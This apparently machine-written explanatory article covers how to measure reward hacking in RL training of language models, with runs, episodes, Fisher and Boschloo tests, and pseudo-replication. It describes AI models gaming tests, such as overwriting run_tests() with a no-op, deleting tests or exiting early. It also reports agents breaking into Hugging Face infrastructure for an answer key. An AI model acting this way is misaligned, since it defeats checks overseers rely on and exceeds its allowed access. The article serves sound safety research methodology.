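# Measuring reward hacking within training runs to gain statistical power when runs are few

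## Training runs, episodes and the problem of few runs

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response, a program or a judge assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward responses become more frequent. The reward only approximates what the designers want. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns high reward without completing the intended task. Programming tasks are especially vulnerable to it because their reward usually comes from running tests on the model's code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known hacks that include deleting or modifying the tests, special-casing the test inputs and exiting early with a success status. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes another, in which agents downloaded a file that already contained the fix.

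Training reinforces a hack just as it would reinforce a real solution, and the model may go on to hack outside the training environment. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, cite an incident in which agents from an internal OpenAI model broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answer key of a cybersecurity benchmark. Unchecked reward hacking is one proposed explanation.

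Researchers therefore test mitigations, which are changes to training meant to reduce hacking, such as a penalty for suspicious answers or an easier set of problems. They train some models with the mitigation and some without, then compare how much the two groups hacked. Because each model is expensive to train, most teams can afford only three to ten per group, and with so few they can easily miss a real effect. But each training run produces tens of thousands of scored answers. A researcher can reduce these to a single verdict, hacked or not, or take finer measurements within the run in the hope of learning more from the same models.

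### A coding task with a loophole

Wong and her co-authors built a coding environment small enough to follow in full. It contains 992 medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a programming-problem website, and they used it to train Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with about four billion parameters. In one exercise, the model must find the median of two sorted lists. The prompt gives the problem statement, followed by a remark that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". It doesn't show that function or mention that the model could change it.

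The loophole comes from how the environment runs the code. If the model's answer defines its own function named run_tests(), that definition replaces the real one, and the environment calls the replacement. A version that does nothing will pass any solution, even a wrong one. Other versions in the trained models' answers check only the examples printed in the problem, or print the test values without comparing them to anything.

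The environment pays 0.5 for code that compiles and a further 3.0 for code that passes the tests, so a response can earn 0, 0.5 or 3.5. An honest solution and a successful hack both earn 3.5. To tell them apart, Wong and colleagues also run the original tests, which don't affect the reward. They label a response a hack when it passes its own run_tests() but fails the original tests. They give different labels to responses that overwrite run_tests() but also solve the problem, and to failed attempts at overwriting it.

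In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) train the same model on the same kind of loophole, but they also count a correct solution as a hack if it comes with a rigged test function. The same answer can therefore be labelled a hack in one data set and not in the other, and every measure built on the labels depends on which definition was used.

Before training, Qwen3-4B solves about 20% of the problems and does not use the loophole. The prompt does not steer it toward the loophole either, so any hacking that appears comes from training. This makes the environment convenient for counting hacks.

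### Episodes, runs, seeds and conditions

An episode is one sampled response that receives a reward; many papers call it a rollout. At each training step the environment draws 16 problems and the model writes 16 responses to each, which makes 256 episodes. The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used to train a well-known reasoning model. GRPO compares the reward of each response with the average reward of all responses to the same problem, and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. In symbols, response i gets the score

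A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

where r_i is its reward.

A rare hack can spread because, on problems that the model cannot solve, it may be the only response that scores above the group average. Suppose that 14 of the 16 responses to a hard problem compile but fail, earning 0.5 each, while two overwrite the tests and earn 3.5 each. The group average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.99. The normalised scores are therefore about +2.6 for the hacks and −0.4 for the failures, so the update pushes the model firmly towards hacking. Had all 16 failed, every normalised score would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the rewards.

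Each such update of the model is a training step. A run is one complete training from a fixed starting point, here 400 steps from the published weights of Qwen3-4B. At 256 episodes per step, a run has 102,400 episodes, or about six and a half passes through the problem set. The responses at each step come from the model as updated by the previous steps, so a few chance hacks early in a run raise the odds of more hacks later.

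A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. In this environment, it sets the order of the problems and initializes the training software's random number generators. Runs that differ only in seed repeat the same training setup, but they can end very differently. When Wong and colleagues replaced the standard problems with easier ones and applied no mitigation, six of ten runs learned to hack, though all ten had the same starting weights, problems and settings.

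A condition is the set of all runs that use the same recipe. One condition might leave the loophole open with no countermeasure, another might add a penalty, and a third might close the loophole to show what training achieves without reward hacking. Wong and colleagues run ten seeds per condition.

### What a run leaves behind

When a run ends, the researcher has a table with one row per episode, recording the step, the problem, the response, its label and its reward. Deng and colleagues kept such tables for 325 runs, with more than 19 million episodes in total. The most useful first summary of a run's table is a curve showing the fraction of episodes at each step that are hacks. Deng and colleagues write this fraction as H_t, where t is the step. For example, if each step has 256 episodes and 64 of those at step 150 are hacks, then H_150 = 0.25.

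Four candidate outcomes for an experiment come out of this one record:

- Per-run verdict: yes if the record meets a stated rule, for example that hacks outnumber correct answers, and no otherwise.
- Hack fraction: the average of H_t over a stated window of steps, or the same proportion on a separate test set.
- Exploit reward share: the reward that hacks collected, divided by all the reward collected in the run.
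- Onset step: the first t at which H_t reaches a stated threshold, such as 0.5.

The table below describes an invented run in blocks of 100 steps. In this run, every response that is neither a hack nor correct still compiles and earns 0.5.

| Steps | Hacks | Correct | Other | Mean reward per episode | Part of it from hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0% | 25% | 75% | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 101–200 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.70 |
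| 201–300 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 3.20 | 2.80 |
| 301–400 | 90% | 6% | 4% | 3.38 | 3.15 |

The run shows reward hacking. The hack fraction depends heavily on the window, at 0.475 over the whole run and 0.90 over the last hundred steps. The exploit reward share is 6.65 / 9.83, or about 0.68. It exceeds the hack fraction because a hack always earns 3.5 while many other responses earn only 0.5. If H_t first reached 0.5 at step 188, the onset step is 188. Mean reward more than doubles as the share of correct answers falls from 25% to 6%, so nobody can identify hacking from the reward curve alone.

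A second invented run has no reward hacking until step 380, when hacking takes hold. Its verdict is also yes, but its hack fraction over the whole run would be around 0.05. Finer measures such as the hack fraction are attractive because they would show a large change if a mitigation turned runs of the first kind into runs of the second, while a count of verdicts would show none.

### Statistical power and the price of a run

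Runs of the same recipe give different results, so two conditions will nearly always differ somewhat even when the mitigation does nothing. A statistical test checks whether the observed difference is larger than chance variation would plausibly produce. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) write α for the probability of reporting an effect that does not exist and β for the probability of missing one that does. Statistical power, 1 − β, is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. Researchers commonly set α at 5% and aim for 80% power.

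Three quantities then determine how many runs an experiment needs: the size δ of the effect, the standard deviation σ between runs of the same condition, and the number n of runs per condition. For a comparison of two averages the textbook approximation is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²,

where 1.96 belongs to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. The square is what hurts, since halving the effect quadruples the bill. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, say, the formula asks for about 16 runs per condition to detect a gain of five percentage points, and about 98 to detect a gain of two.

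Solving the formula for effect size gives the smallest effect that a given number of runs can detect with 80% power. This is about 1.25 standard deviations with ten runs per condition, 1.8 with five, and 2.3 with three. The true thresholds are somewhat higher, because the researcher must also estimate σ from the same few runs.

σ is also not reliably small, and scores may not follow a bell curve. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two standard algorithms 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. Only about a third of the resulting score distributions were compatible with a bell curve; others were lopsided or had two peaks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed. These tasks involve simulated bodies, not language models, but we would also expect two peaks if six runs in a condition hacked and four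 did not.

Small samples can make equivalent algorithms look different and variable results look stable. Colas and colleagues compared two algorithms with five seeds each and got a p-value of 0.031, below the usual 5% threshold, although the two performed the same. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three seeds were too few to resolve the order of the competing methods. On two tasks, the margin of error was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 gave different results. Close agreement among three runs is therefore weak evidence that a training recipe is stable.

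The obvious remedy is to do more runs, but each one takes a lot of compute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that researchers typically did three to ten runs, and attributed this to the compute that more would require. In the coding environment, Deng and colleagues put one run of Qwen3-4B at about 49 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). Those runs averaged about 193 steps; ten runs on another loophole, which all went to 400 steps, took about 74 GPU-hours each. On the newer H200 chip, Wong and colleagues needed 8 to 12 GPU-hours per run. The 200-step runs of an earlier version of their environment, from December 2025, took about three hours on four H200s, or about 12 GPU-hours.

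A university group has enough computing power for one such run, but the formula asks for 98 runs per condition in the two-point example. With two conditions and 49 GPU-hours per run, the experiment would take about 9,600 GPU-hours, more than the roughly 9,000 that Deng and colleagues used for their entire collection. These figures are for a model with four billion parameters, far smaller than the models whose hacking causes most concern.

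Larger budgets do not necessarily solve the problem either, because researchers have good reasons to spend them on testing more conditions. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs cover 33 settings, with about ten runs each. Wong and colleagues trained 670 runs, again with ten seeds per experiment. Each comparison between two conditions therefore still rested on about 20 runs.

Those 20 runs contain about two million labelled episodes, but some researchers explicitly avoid treating each episode as a separate data point. For example, *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) averages the three evaluation episodes of each seed, because episodes from the same seed are not independent, and computes its uncertainty from the ten averages. Can the many episodes of a run make up for the small number of runs?

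## Scoring each run as hacked or not

Scoring each run as hacked or not gives one observation per run, so comparing two conditions means comparing two counts, such as five of five runs hacked versus one of five.

### Verdict rules

Wong and colleagues classify a model as reward hacking at a given training step if more of its responses exploit the loophole than solve the problem correctly. They also count it as hacking if its answers have degenerated, meaning it solves fewer than half as many problems as before training. For each condition, they report the percentage of runs that hacked or degenerated.

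The degeneration clause prevents a mitigation that wrecks the model from looking successful. It rarely matters, since only 12 of their 670 runs degenerated. But one of the 12 used a version of the environment that had no loophole and rewarded partly correct code. The rule counts that run as hacked even though there was nothing to hack, so it is safer to report degenerate runs separately.

In earlier experiments, from December 2025, the same researchers counted the runs in which hacking "broke out" above 20%. This rule and the newer one can give different results. If 24% of a model's responses are hacks and 31% are correct, the run is hacked under the older rule but clean under the newer one. Under either rule, a run can also cross the threshold for a few steps and fall back, so a complete rule needs to specify which steps count, for example the last 20.

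Scoring each run as hacked or not is useful to a developer who is about to train one model and wants to know the chance that the run will go wrong. The share of hacked runs directly estimates that chance. The mean hack fraction doesn't, because a mean of 0.45 could come from ten runs that each hack 45% of the time, or from five that hack 90% of the time and five that never do.

A run's verdict is also robust to small labelling errors. Suppose a labeller wrongly flags 2% of honest responses and misses 5% of hacks. A run with no hacking would have a measured hack fraction of 0.02, and a run with a true fraction of 0.90 would have a measured fraction of about 0.86. Any sensible threshold would give both runs the same verdicts as perfect labels would.

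Scoring each run as hacked or not loses little information when runs fall into two clearly separate groups. Most of the December runs did, as hacking either stayed close to zero or rose to between 40% and 60% of responses. The loss is greater when runs are spread evenly between the extremes.

When runs are few, scoring each one as hacked or not gives a very imprecise estimate of the chance of hacking. If none of five runs hacks, the 95% confidence interval for that chance extends from 0% to 52%. If six of ten hack, it extends from 26% to 88%.

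### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test is the standard way to compare two small counts. If the mitigation does nothing, the same runs would have hacked in either condition, and chance alone determined which condition each run was in. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, that chance would split the hacked runs at least as unevenly as the experiment did.

With three runs per condition, the most extreme result in favor of a mitigation is that all three unmitigated runs hack and no mitigated run does. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs hacked. One puts all three hacked runs in the unmitigated condition and one puts them all in the mitigated condition, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Fisher's test therefore cannot give a significant result at the 5% level with three runs per condition, however well the mitigation works.

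With four runs per condition there are 70 ways to place four hacks, and complete separation gives p = 2/70 = 0.029. With five there are 252, and it gives p = 0.008. For less tidy results the general formula is

P(a, b) = C(n₁, a) × C(n₂, b) / C(n₁ + n₂, a + b),

where a of the n₁ runs in one condition and b of the n₂ runs in the other hacked, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The p-value adds up this probability over the observed split and all splits that are at least as unlikely.

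### How much power a count of verdicts has

The power is the total probability, under the effect of interest, of all the results that would be significant. With five runs per condition, three results in favour of the mitigation are significant: 5 hacked runs without the mitigation against 0 with it (p = 0.008), 5 against 1 (p = 0.048) and 4 against 0 (also p = 0.048).

If a run hacks with probability 0.9 without the mitigation and 0.3 with it, the probability that all five unmitigated runs hack is 0.590, and the probability that at most one mitigated run hacks is 0.528. Both happen with probability 0.312. The 4-against-0 result, in which four unmitigated runs and no mitigated runs hack, adds 0.328 × 0.168 = 0.055. The power is therefore about 37%, so the experiment would miss this large effect nearly two times in three.

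The table gives our calculations of power for Fisher's test at the two-sided 5% level.

| Chance that a run hacks, without and with the mitigation | 5 runs per condition | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 74% | 96% | over 99% |
| 90% and 30% | 37% | 67% | 98% |
| 90% and 50% | 12% | 30% | 74% |
| 100% and 60% | 9% | 37% | 95% |

Five runs per condition give less than the usual target of 80% power, even for a mitigation that cuts the chance of hacking from 90% to 10%. Ten runs are enough to detect that drop but none of the others. With 20 runs, the drop in the last row is much easier to detect than the one in the row above, though both are 40 percentage points, because a condition in which every run hacks adds no chance variation.

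Adding a run can lower power. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) works through the case of four runs per condition, tested in one direction at the 2.5% level. The result is significant only if every run without the mitigation hacks and every run with it stays clean, so the power is p₁⁴ × (1 − p₂)⁴, where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of hacking without and with the mitigation. For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.3, the power is 16%. Adding a fifth mitigated run lowers it to 11%, because a significant result still requires every mitigated run to stay clean, and there are now five of them.

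### Hard and easy problems

Wong and colleagues' comparison of problem sets gives an example from real runs. Without a mitigation, all ten runs hacked on the standard problems, and six of ten hacked on the easier ones. The untrained model already solves 49% of the easier problems.

Of these 20 runs, 16 hacked and four stayed clean. If difficulty made no difference, the probability that all four clean runs would land in the easy condition is C(10, 4) / C(20, 4) = 210/4845, or 0.043. Doubling it to allow for the opposite result gives p = 0.087 by our calculation. A 40-point difference with ten runs per condition is thus not significant at the 5% level under Fisher's test. (The same runs differ more clearly in when hacking began.)

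Stopping too early does not seem to explain the clean runs. Wong and colleagues continued the easy-set runs from 400 to 800 steps, and the hacking rates barely changed.

A somewhat larger difference is statistically significant. In another condition on the standard set, the researchers removed every response labelled as a hack before each update. Four of ten runs still hacked, compared with ten of ten without the filter (Fisher's test, p = 0.011).

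### What Barnard's and Boschloo's tests recover

Fisher's test is conservative, meaning it produces false alarms less often than the stated 5%. The hard-and-easy comparison shows why. The test treats the total of 16 hacked runs as fixed, and 16 hacks can be split between two groups of ten in only five ways. The most lopsided split, 10 against 6, has a p-value of 0.087, the smallest the test could give. The next most lopsided, 9 against 7, has a p-value of 0.58.

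Because the possible p-values are so far apart, the test can rarely produce one just under 0.05, and its false positive rate stays well below the permitted 5%. By our calculation, Fisher's test with ten runs per condition gives a false positive at most 1.3% of the time. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* traces this conservatism mainly to the gaps between possible p-values, which affect tests that fix the total much more than tests that don't. Tests on averages can instead give too many false positives. When Colas and colleagues repeatedly split runs of a single algorithm into two groups of five, the bootstrap, a common resampling method, found a "significant" difference about 10% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

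In the 1940s the statistician George Barnard proposed leaving the total free. Tests of this kind are called unconditional, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Assume that runs in both conditions hack with the same unknown probability π.
2. Rank all possible results by how strongly they suggest a difference, and mark those that rank at least as high as the observed one.
3. Add up the probability of the marked results for every value of π from 0 to 1, and take the largest sum as the p-value.

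Taking the largest sum guarantees that the false-alarm rate stays below 5% whatever π is. The tests differ in how they rank results. One version of Barnard's approach ranks them by the difference between the two proportions divided by its standard error. Boschloo's test ranks them by Fisher's p-value, and Fay and Hunsberger note that Boschloo's test is uniformly more powerful than Fisher's.

Comparing 10 of 10 runs hacked with 6 of 10 now involves 121 possible results instead of five. The sum is largest at π = 0.5, where it gives Boschloo's p-value of 0.042. The version of Barnard's test just described sums over the same results, so it gives the same p-value. The difference between hard and easy problems is significant under these tests but not under Fisher's.

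In small samples, unconditional tests have much more power than Fisher's test across a range of effects. Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, computed the power of several tests with ten observations per group. For true rates of 1% and 51%, Fisher's test had 60% power and three unconditional tests had 80%. All four tests kept false alarms within the same limit. Averaged over all pairs of rates, the gap was about ten percentage points. They recommend moving away from Fisher's test in small samples unless the inference rests on random assignment.

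For the effects in the power table, we calculate that using Boschloo's test instead of Fisher's exact test with ten runs per condition raises the power from 67% to 82% for hacking chances of 90% and 30%, and from 37% to 62% for 100% and 60%. With five runs per condition, the power doesn't change, because the same results are significant under both tests. With three, complete separation (every run hacks in one condition and none in the other) has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031 instead of 0.10. An experiment with three runs per condition can therefore reach significance, although for hacking chances of 90% and 30% it would do so only a quarter of the time.

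Not everyone accepts that this extra power is a reason to switch. Fay and Hunsberger recount the statistician Frank Yates's argument for Fisher's approach. Applied here, his argument is that the total number of hacked runs gives very little information about whether the mitigation works, so the analyst may as well treat it as fixed. Yates also thought that the power argument relied too much on a fixed significance level, and wanted researchers to report the p-value itself.

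Yates has a point about the hard-and-easy comparison. The p-values 0.087 and 0.042 come from the same 20 runs, and it would be odd to call the effect of difficulty established under one test and absent under the other. The runs give moderate evidence that easier problems reduce hacking. For planning an experiment, though, the power argument seems stronger, because a researcher limited to ten runs per condition loses a good deal of power by choosing Fisher's test. The researcher has to choose the test before seeing the results, because trying both and reporting the smaller p-value removes the guarantee on false alarms.

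A simpler fix is the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For 10 against 6, the mid-p-value is 0.043, half of Fisher's 0.087 and almost the same as Boschloo's value. It does not guarantee the 5% limit, but Fay and Hunsberger find that it often approximates the unconditional tests well.

### Borderline runs and moving thresholds

If the verdict on a run depends on where the threshold is set, no statistical test can fix that. In an invented experiment with five runs per condition, all five unmitigated runs end with hack fractions above 0.8. The mitigated runs end at 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.24 and 0.85, and 31% of the responses in the run that ends at 0.24 are correct.

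If a run counts as hacked when hacks outnumber correct answers, one of the five mitigated runs hacked, and Fisher's test gives p = 0.048. If the threshold is a hack fraction of 20%, two of them hacked, and p rises to 0.17. Whether the paper reports a significant mitigation therefore depends on how one borderline run is scored. With five runs per condition, rescoring one run changes the estimated chance of hacking by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points if there were 50 runs.

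Researchers can avoid picking a threshold that suits their results by fixing the rule before training starts and also reporting the results at nearby thresholds. If each run gets the same verdict at any threshold between 10% and 50%, the exact choice within that range doesn't matter. Otherwise, readers should see each run's hack fraction.

Another weakness of the rule that compares hacks with correct answers is that its threshold depends on how hard the problems are. A model that solves half of the easy problems must hack more than half the time to count as hacked, but one that solves a fifth of the hard problems need only hack more than a fifth of the time. Some of the gap between ten hacked runs and six could therefore come from the rule. This effect is probably small if hacking in these runs mostly stayed near zero or took over completely, but a fixed threshold would eliminate it.

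In some environments, classifying each run as hacked or not is the wrong way to measure the outcome. Wong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to answer patients' medical questions, with a reward that gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The model sometimes agreed with mistaken diagnoses even before training, so no run started free of hacking. For that environment, they compared hacking rates instead of counting hacked runs.

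## Why episodes from one run are not independent observations

Responses from the same trained model tend to be alike, so a hacking rate is not as much more precise than a count of hacked runs as its number of episodes suggests. A researcher who trains five models per condition and labels 256 responses from each has 1,280 responses per condition, but they come from only five runs. A standard test that treats those responses as independent will find even small differences between two conditions significant.

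### Where the correlation comes from

Responses to the same problem tend to get the same label. Since Wong and colleagues do not count correct solutions as hacks, a problem the model can easily solve produces few hacks, while a problem beyond its ability produces many once the model has learned the loophole. The 256 responses in a training step cover only 16 problems, so they contain less information than responses to 256 different problems would.

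Hack rates at consecutive steps are also correlated, because a single update changes the model's weights only slightly. If 60% of responses are hacks at step 200, the fraction at step 201 will be close to 60%, so measuring it adds little information.

The run's own history has the most lasting effect, because early rewarded hacks make later ones more likely. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from Prime Intellect, which offers hosted AI training, shows how strong this amplification can be. The researchers asked a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, for stories about an ancient forest and, without telling the model, gave extra reward whenever a story contained a chosen word.

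"Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of the stories before training and in 47.7% after 100 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and reached half of all stories in 45 steps, and "midnight" started at 1.56% and reached half in 18. In related experiments, the word "silver" stayed near zero for a while and then spread to about half of the responses within roughly 20 steps.

Luck at the start of a run can therefore have large consequences. At 128 responses per step, a word that appears in 0.16% of stories turns up about once every five steps. By our calculation, nearly one run in five would produce it in the very first step, while about one in twenty would still not have produced it after 15 steps. Prime Intellect's experiments with a planted reward demonstrate amplification, but they don't show how far apart repeated runs end up, because Prime Intellect gives a single figure for each word. The coding runs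 on the easier problems show that repeated runs can end up very far apart.

Pólya's urn is a simple mathematical model of this kind of feedback. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and after each draw the experimenter puts the ball back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at a different value in each urn, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Ten thousand draws from one urn give a very accurate estimate of that urn's share but almost no information about where the next urn will settle.

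### The variance of a condition's average

A two-level model separates the differences between runs from the differences between episodes of the same run:

y_ij = μ + u_i + e_ij.

Here y_ij is 1 if episode j of run i is a hack and 0 otherwise. The term μ is the average hack fraction over all the runs the recipe could produce, u_i is run i's deviation from that average, and e_ij is the episode's remaining deviation. The between-run variance σ_b² is the variance of u_i, and the within-run variance σ_w² is the variance of e_ij.

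Averaging m episodes of one run shrinks the within-run variance to σ_w²/m. It does nothing to u_i, because every episode of the run contains the same u_i. The run's average therefore has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/m, and the average of n independent runs has variance

(σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / n.

More episodes reduce only the second term in the bracket, so the variance cannot fall below σ_b²/n, however large m becomes. Only more runs can lower that limit.

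The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between runs:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

If ρ is 0, two episodes of the same run are no more alike than two episodes of different runs. If ρ is 1, all episodes of a run have the same label. With σ² for the total variance, the variance of the condition's average becomes

(σ² / nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part before the bracket is the variance that nm independent episodes would give. The bracketed part is the design effect, the factor by which correlation within runs inflates that variance. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative.

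In an invented example, a run ends with a hack fraction of either 0.8 or 0, with equal chance. The average is 0.4 and every run lies 0.4 away from it, so the between-run variance σ_b² is 0.4² = 0.16. Labels within a hacking run have variance 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and labels within a clean run have none, so the within-run variance σ_w² averages 0.08. The intraclass correlation is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 0.67.

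With five runs and 256 episodes from each, the design effect is 1 + 255 × 2/3 = 171, so the 1,280 episodes give about as much information as 7.5 independent ones. The standard error of the average is 0.179. A researcher who treated the episodes as independent would calculate 0.014, about one-thirteenth of the correct value.

The table extends the example to other numbers of runs and episodes.

| Runs | Episodes per run | Actual standard error | Standard error assuming independence | Equivalent independent episodes |
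|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.182 | 0.055 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 256 | 0.179 | 0.014 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.179 | 0.002 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.128 | 0.039 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.091 | 0.027 | 29.1 |

Going from 16 to 10,000 episodes per run barely changes the actual standard error, but it makes the naive one 25 times smaller. Ten runs with a total of 160 episodes give a better estimate than five runs with a total of 50,000. Episodes beyond the first in each run still help a little. With five runs, they raise the equivalent number of independent episodes from 5 to 7.5, because a run's hack fraction is more informative than a single yes-or-no label. A few dozen episodes per run are enough to measure that fraction well.

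The naive standard error is most misleading when a mitigation has no effect. Suppose both conditions follow the recipe in the example, with five runs each. One extra hacking run moves a condition's average by 0.16, which is many naive standard errors, so a test on the pooled episodes will find a significant difference whenever the two conditions contain different numbers of hacking runs. The numbers are equal with probability 252/1024, so the test produces a false positive about 75% of the time instead of 5%.

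Episodes provide much more information when all runs of a recipe end with similar hack fractions. If hack fractions varied across runs around 0.4 with a standard deviation of only 0.02, ρ would be about 0.0017, and the 1,280 episodes would provide as much information as about 900 independent ones. Within-run data is less useful when runs differ more, and in reward hacking they often differ a great deal.

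An estimate of ρ from a handful of runs can be badly wrong, which makes it an unreliable way to correct the naive standard error. In the example, all five runs end the same way in one experiment out of 16, and with three runs this happens in one out of four. The between-run variance then appears to be zero and the episodes look independent, although the true ρ is still 0.67.

The two-level model also ignores the correlation between responses to the same problem. If that correlation were 0.3 within a run, 256 responses to 16 problems would provide about as much information as 47 independent responses from that run. In the example, this would raise σ_w²/m from 0.0003 to 0.0017, still far below the between-run variance of 0.16. Testing each model on more problems would reduce σ_w²/m but not the between-run variance.

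### Pseudo-replication in schools and fields

Education researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. Neil Klar and Allan Donner's *The impact of EF Lindquist's 1940 text Statistical Analysis in Educational Research*, in the James Lind Library, describes this history in relation to cluster-randomised trials. These trials assign whole groups, such as schools or villages, to a treatment instead of assigning individuals.

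In a textbook, Everet Lindquist analysed the test scores of 3,646 pupils in 24 schools. Treating the pupils as independent overstated the precision of the average score by a factor of four. If that factor refers to the standard error, the design effect was 16, and with about 152 pupils per school, the intraclass correlation was only about 0.10. Even a weak resemblance between pupils of the same school greatly reduces the precision of the average when each school contributes many pupils.

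Lindquist also criticised a design that education researchers had often used, in which five schools teach by one method, five teach by another, and the analyst pools the scores of all the pupils under each method. The result may look significant purely because the schools differ. An experiment with five training runs per condition has the same structure, with runs in place of schools and episodes in place of pupils.

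Lindquist advised analysing the results by school. According to Klar and Donner, education researchers were still debating the point 40 years later, and health researchers widely noticed it only after Jerome Cornfield's 1978 article.

The word "pseudoreplication" comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, used it for testing a treatment effect when the treatments have no replicates or the replicates are not independent. He found this mistake in 48 of 176 experimental studies, nearly half of the 101 that used statistical tests.

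One of his examples shows why collecting more data makes the problem worse. A researcher tests whether a herbicide affects beetles, when in fact it doesn't, by spraying one half of a field and leaving the other half alone. One half happens to have 52 beetles per square metre and the other 50. With three samples from each half, a t-test gives a false positive 6% of the time. This rises to 16% with 30 samples and 88% with 300, because the test gets better at detecting a difference that has nothing to do with the herbicide. If the researcher instead sprays randomly chosen small plots all over the field, the rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

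Training runs that start from identical weights don't stay identical, even apart from the effect of a mitigation, so a difference between one mitigated run and one unmitigated run could easily come from the seed. Hurlbert made a similar point about ecology experiments. Even if ponds or plots are alike before treatment, they must also remain identical afterwards, apart from the effect of the treatment.

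Engineers make the same mistake with simulations. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in a single run and reports a sample size of one million, despite having observed only one experimental unit a million times. Krishnamachari recommends summarising each independent run by one number and calculating the statistics from those numbers. Hurlbert gives the same advice and adds that more elaborate analyses of the individual samples are no better at detecting a treatment effect.

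Even whole runs are not always independent. To save compute, a researcher might train one model halfway and then start ten runs from that checkpoint, each with a new seed. If hacking had already begun by then, all ten would inherit it, and they would show only how the second half of training varies. Marosi and Antal (2026) had runs with this structure in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, a study of how quickly models regain a skill whose training data had been withheld. Their main analysis covered 312 runs branched from 27 source runs, and it included a separate term for each source run so that the fit did not treat the 312 as unrelated.

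### Two tests on reward hacking data

The December 2025 experiments on the earlier version of the coding environment used three seeds per condition and compared each mitigation with a baseline of models trained without the loophole. The researchers sampled ten answers to each test problem from every trained model, which gave 30 scores per problem in each condition. They averaged the 30 scores and compared the averages of two conditions, problem by problem, with a paired t-test.

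A paired t-test compares the mean difference within pairs to how much those differences vary from pair to pair. Here, each difference is between two conditions on the same problem. As the researchers describe the test, they average over seeds first, so the pairs are problems and the error term reflects variation between problems, not an overall shift in one run's hacking rate. If one run in three hacks on nearly every problem, it raises the condition's average on nearly every problem, and this consistency makes the result look like strong evidence of a difference between the recipes.

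An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that one mitigated run hacks in 80% of its answers, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between problems, while the other two mitigated runs and all three baseline runs never hack. The mean difference is 0.27. With the 113 test problems used in December, its standard error across problems is about 0.009, so the t-statistic is about 28 and the p-value is practically zero. A t-test on the six run averages has a standard error of 0.27 and a t-statistic of 1, which is far from significant. Fisher's test, comparing one hacked run in three with none in three, gives a p-value of 1.

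The researchers wanted to check that a mitigated model hacked no more than the baseline, so an underestimated standard error would more often count against a mitigation than in its favour. The larger risk was that three runs without hacking would make an unreliable mitigation look safe. Even with no hacking in three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of hacking in a run reaches 71%.

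Something like this may have happened with the filter that drops hacked responses before each update. In December, three runs with the filter averaged 0.9% hacking, but four of ten runs hacked in the newer experiments by Wong and colleagues. The newer runs had 400 steps instead of 200, which could explain part of the change. But even if 40% of runs hack, there is about a 22% chance that none of three runs will.

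In their November 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues tested whether 70 features of hacked responses were correlated with an automatic judge's accuracy on those responses. They found 37 p-values below 0.05, compared with about 3.5 expected by chance, and all 37 survived a correction for the number of tests. The researchers note that responses from the same run are not independent, so readers should treat the p-values as approximate.

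The approximation could be rough. The published correlations and p-values imply that the analysis used about 5,300 responses. For a correlation between two quantities, the design effect is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂, where m is the number of responses per run and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the quantities' intraclass correlations. If, for illustration, the responses came equally from ten runs and both intraclass correlations were 0.1, the design effect would be about 6.3.

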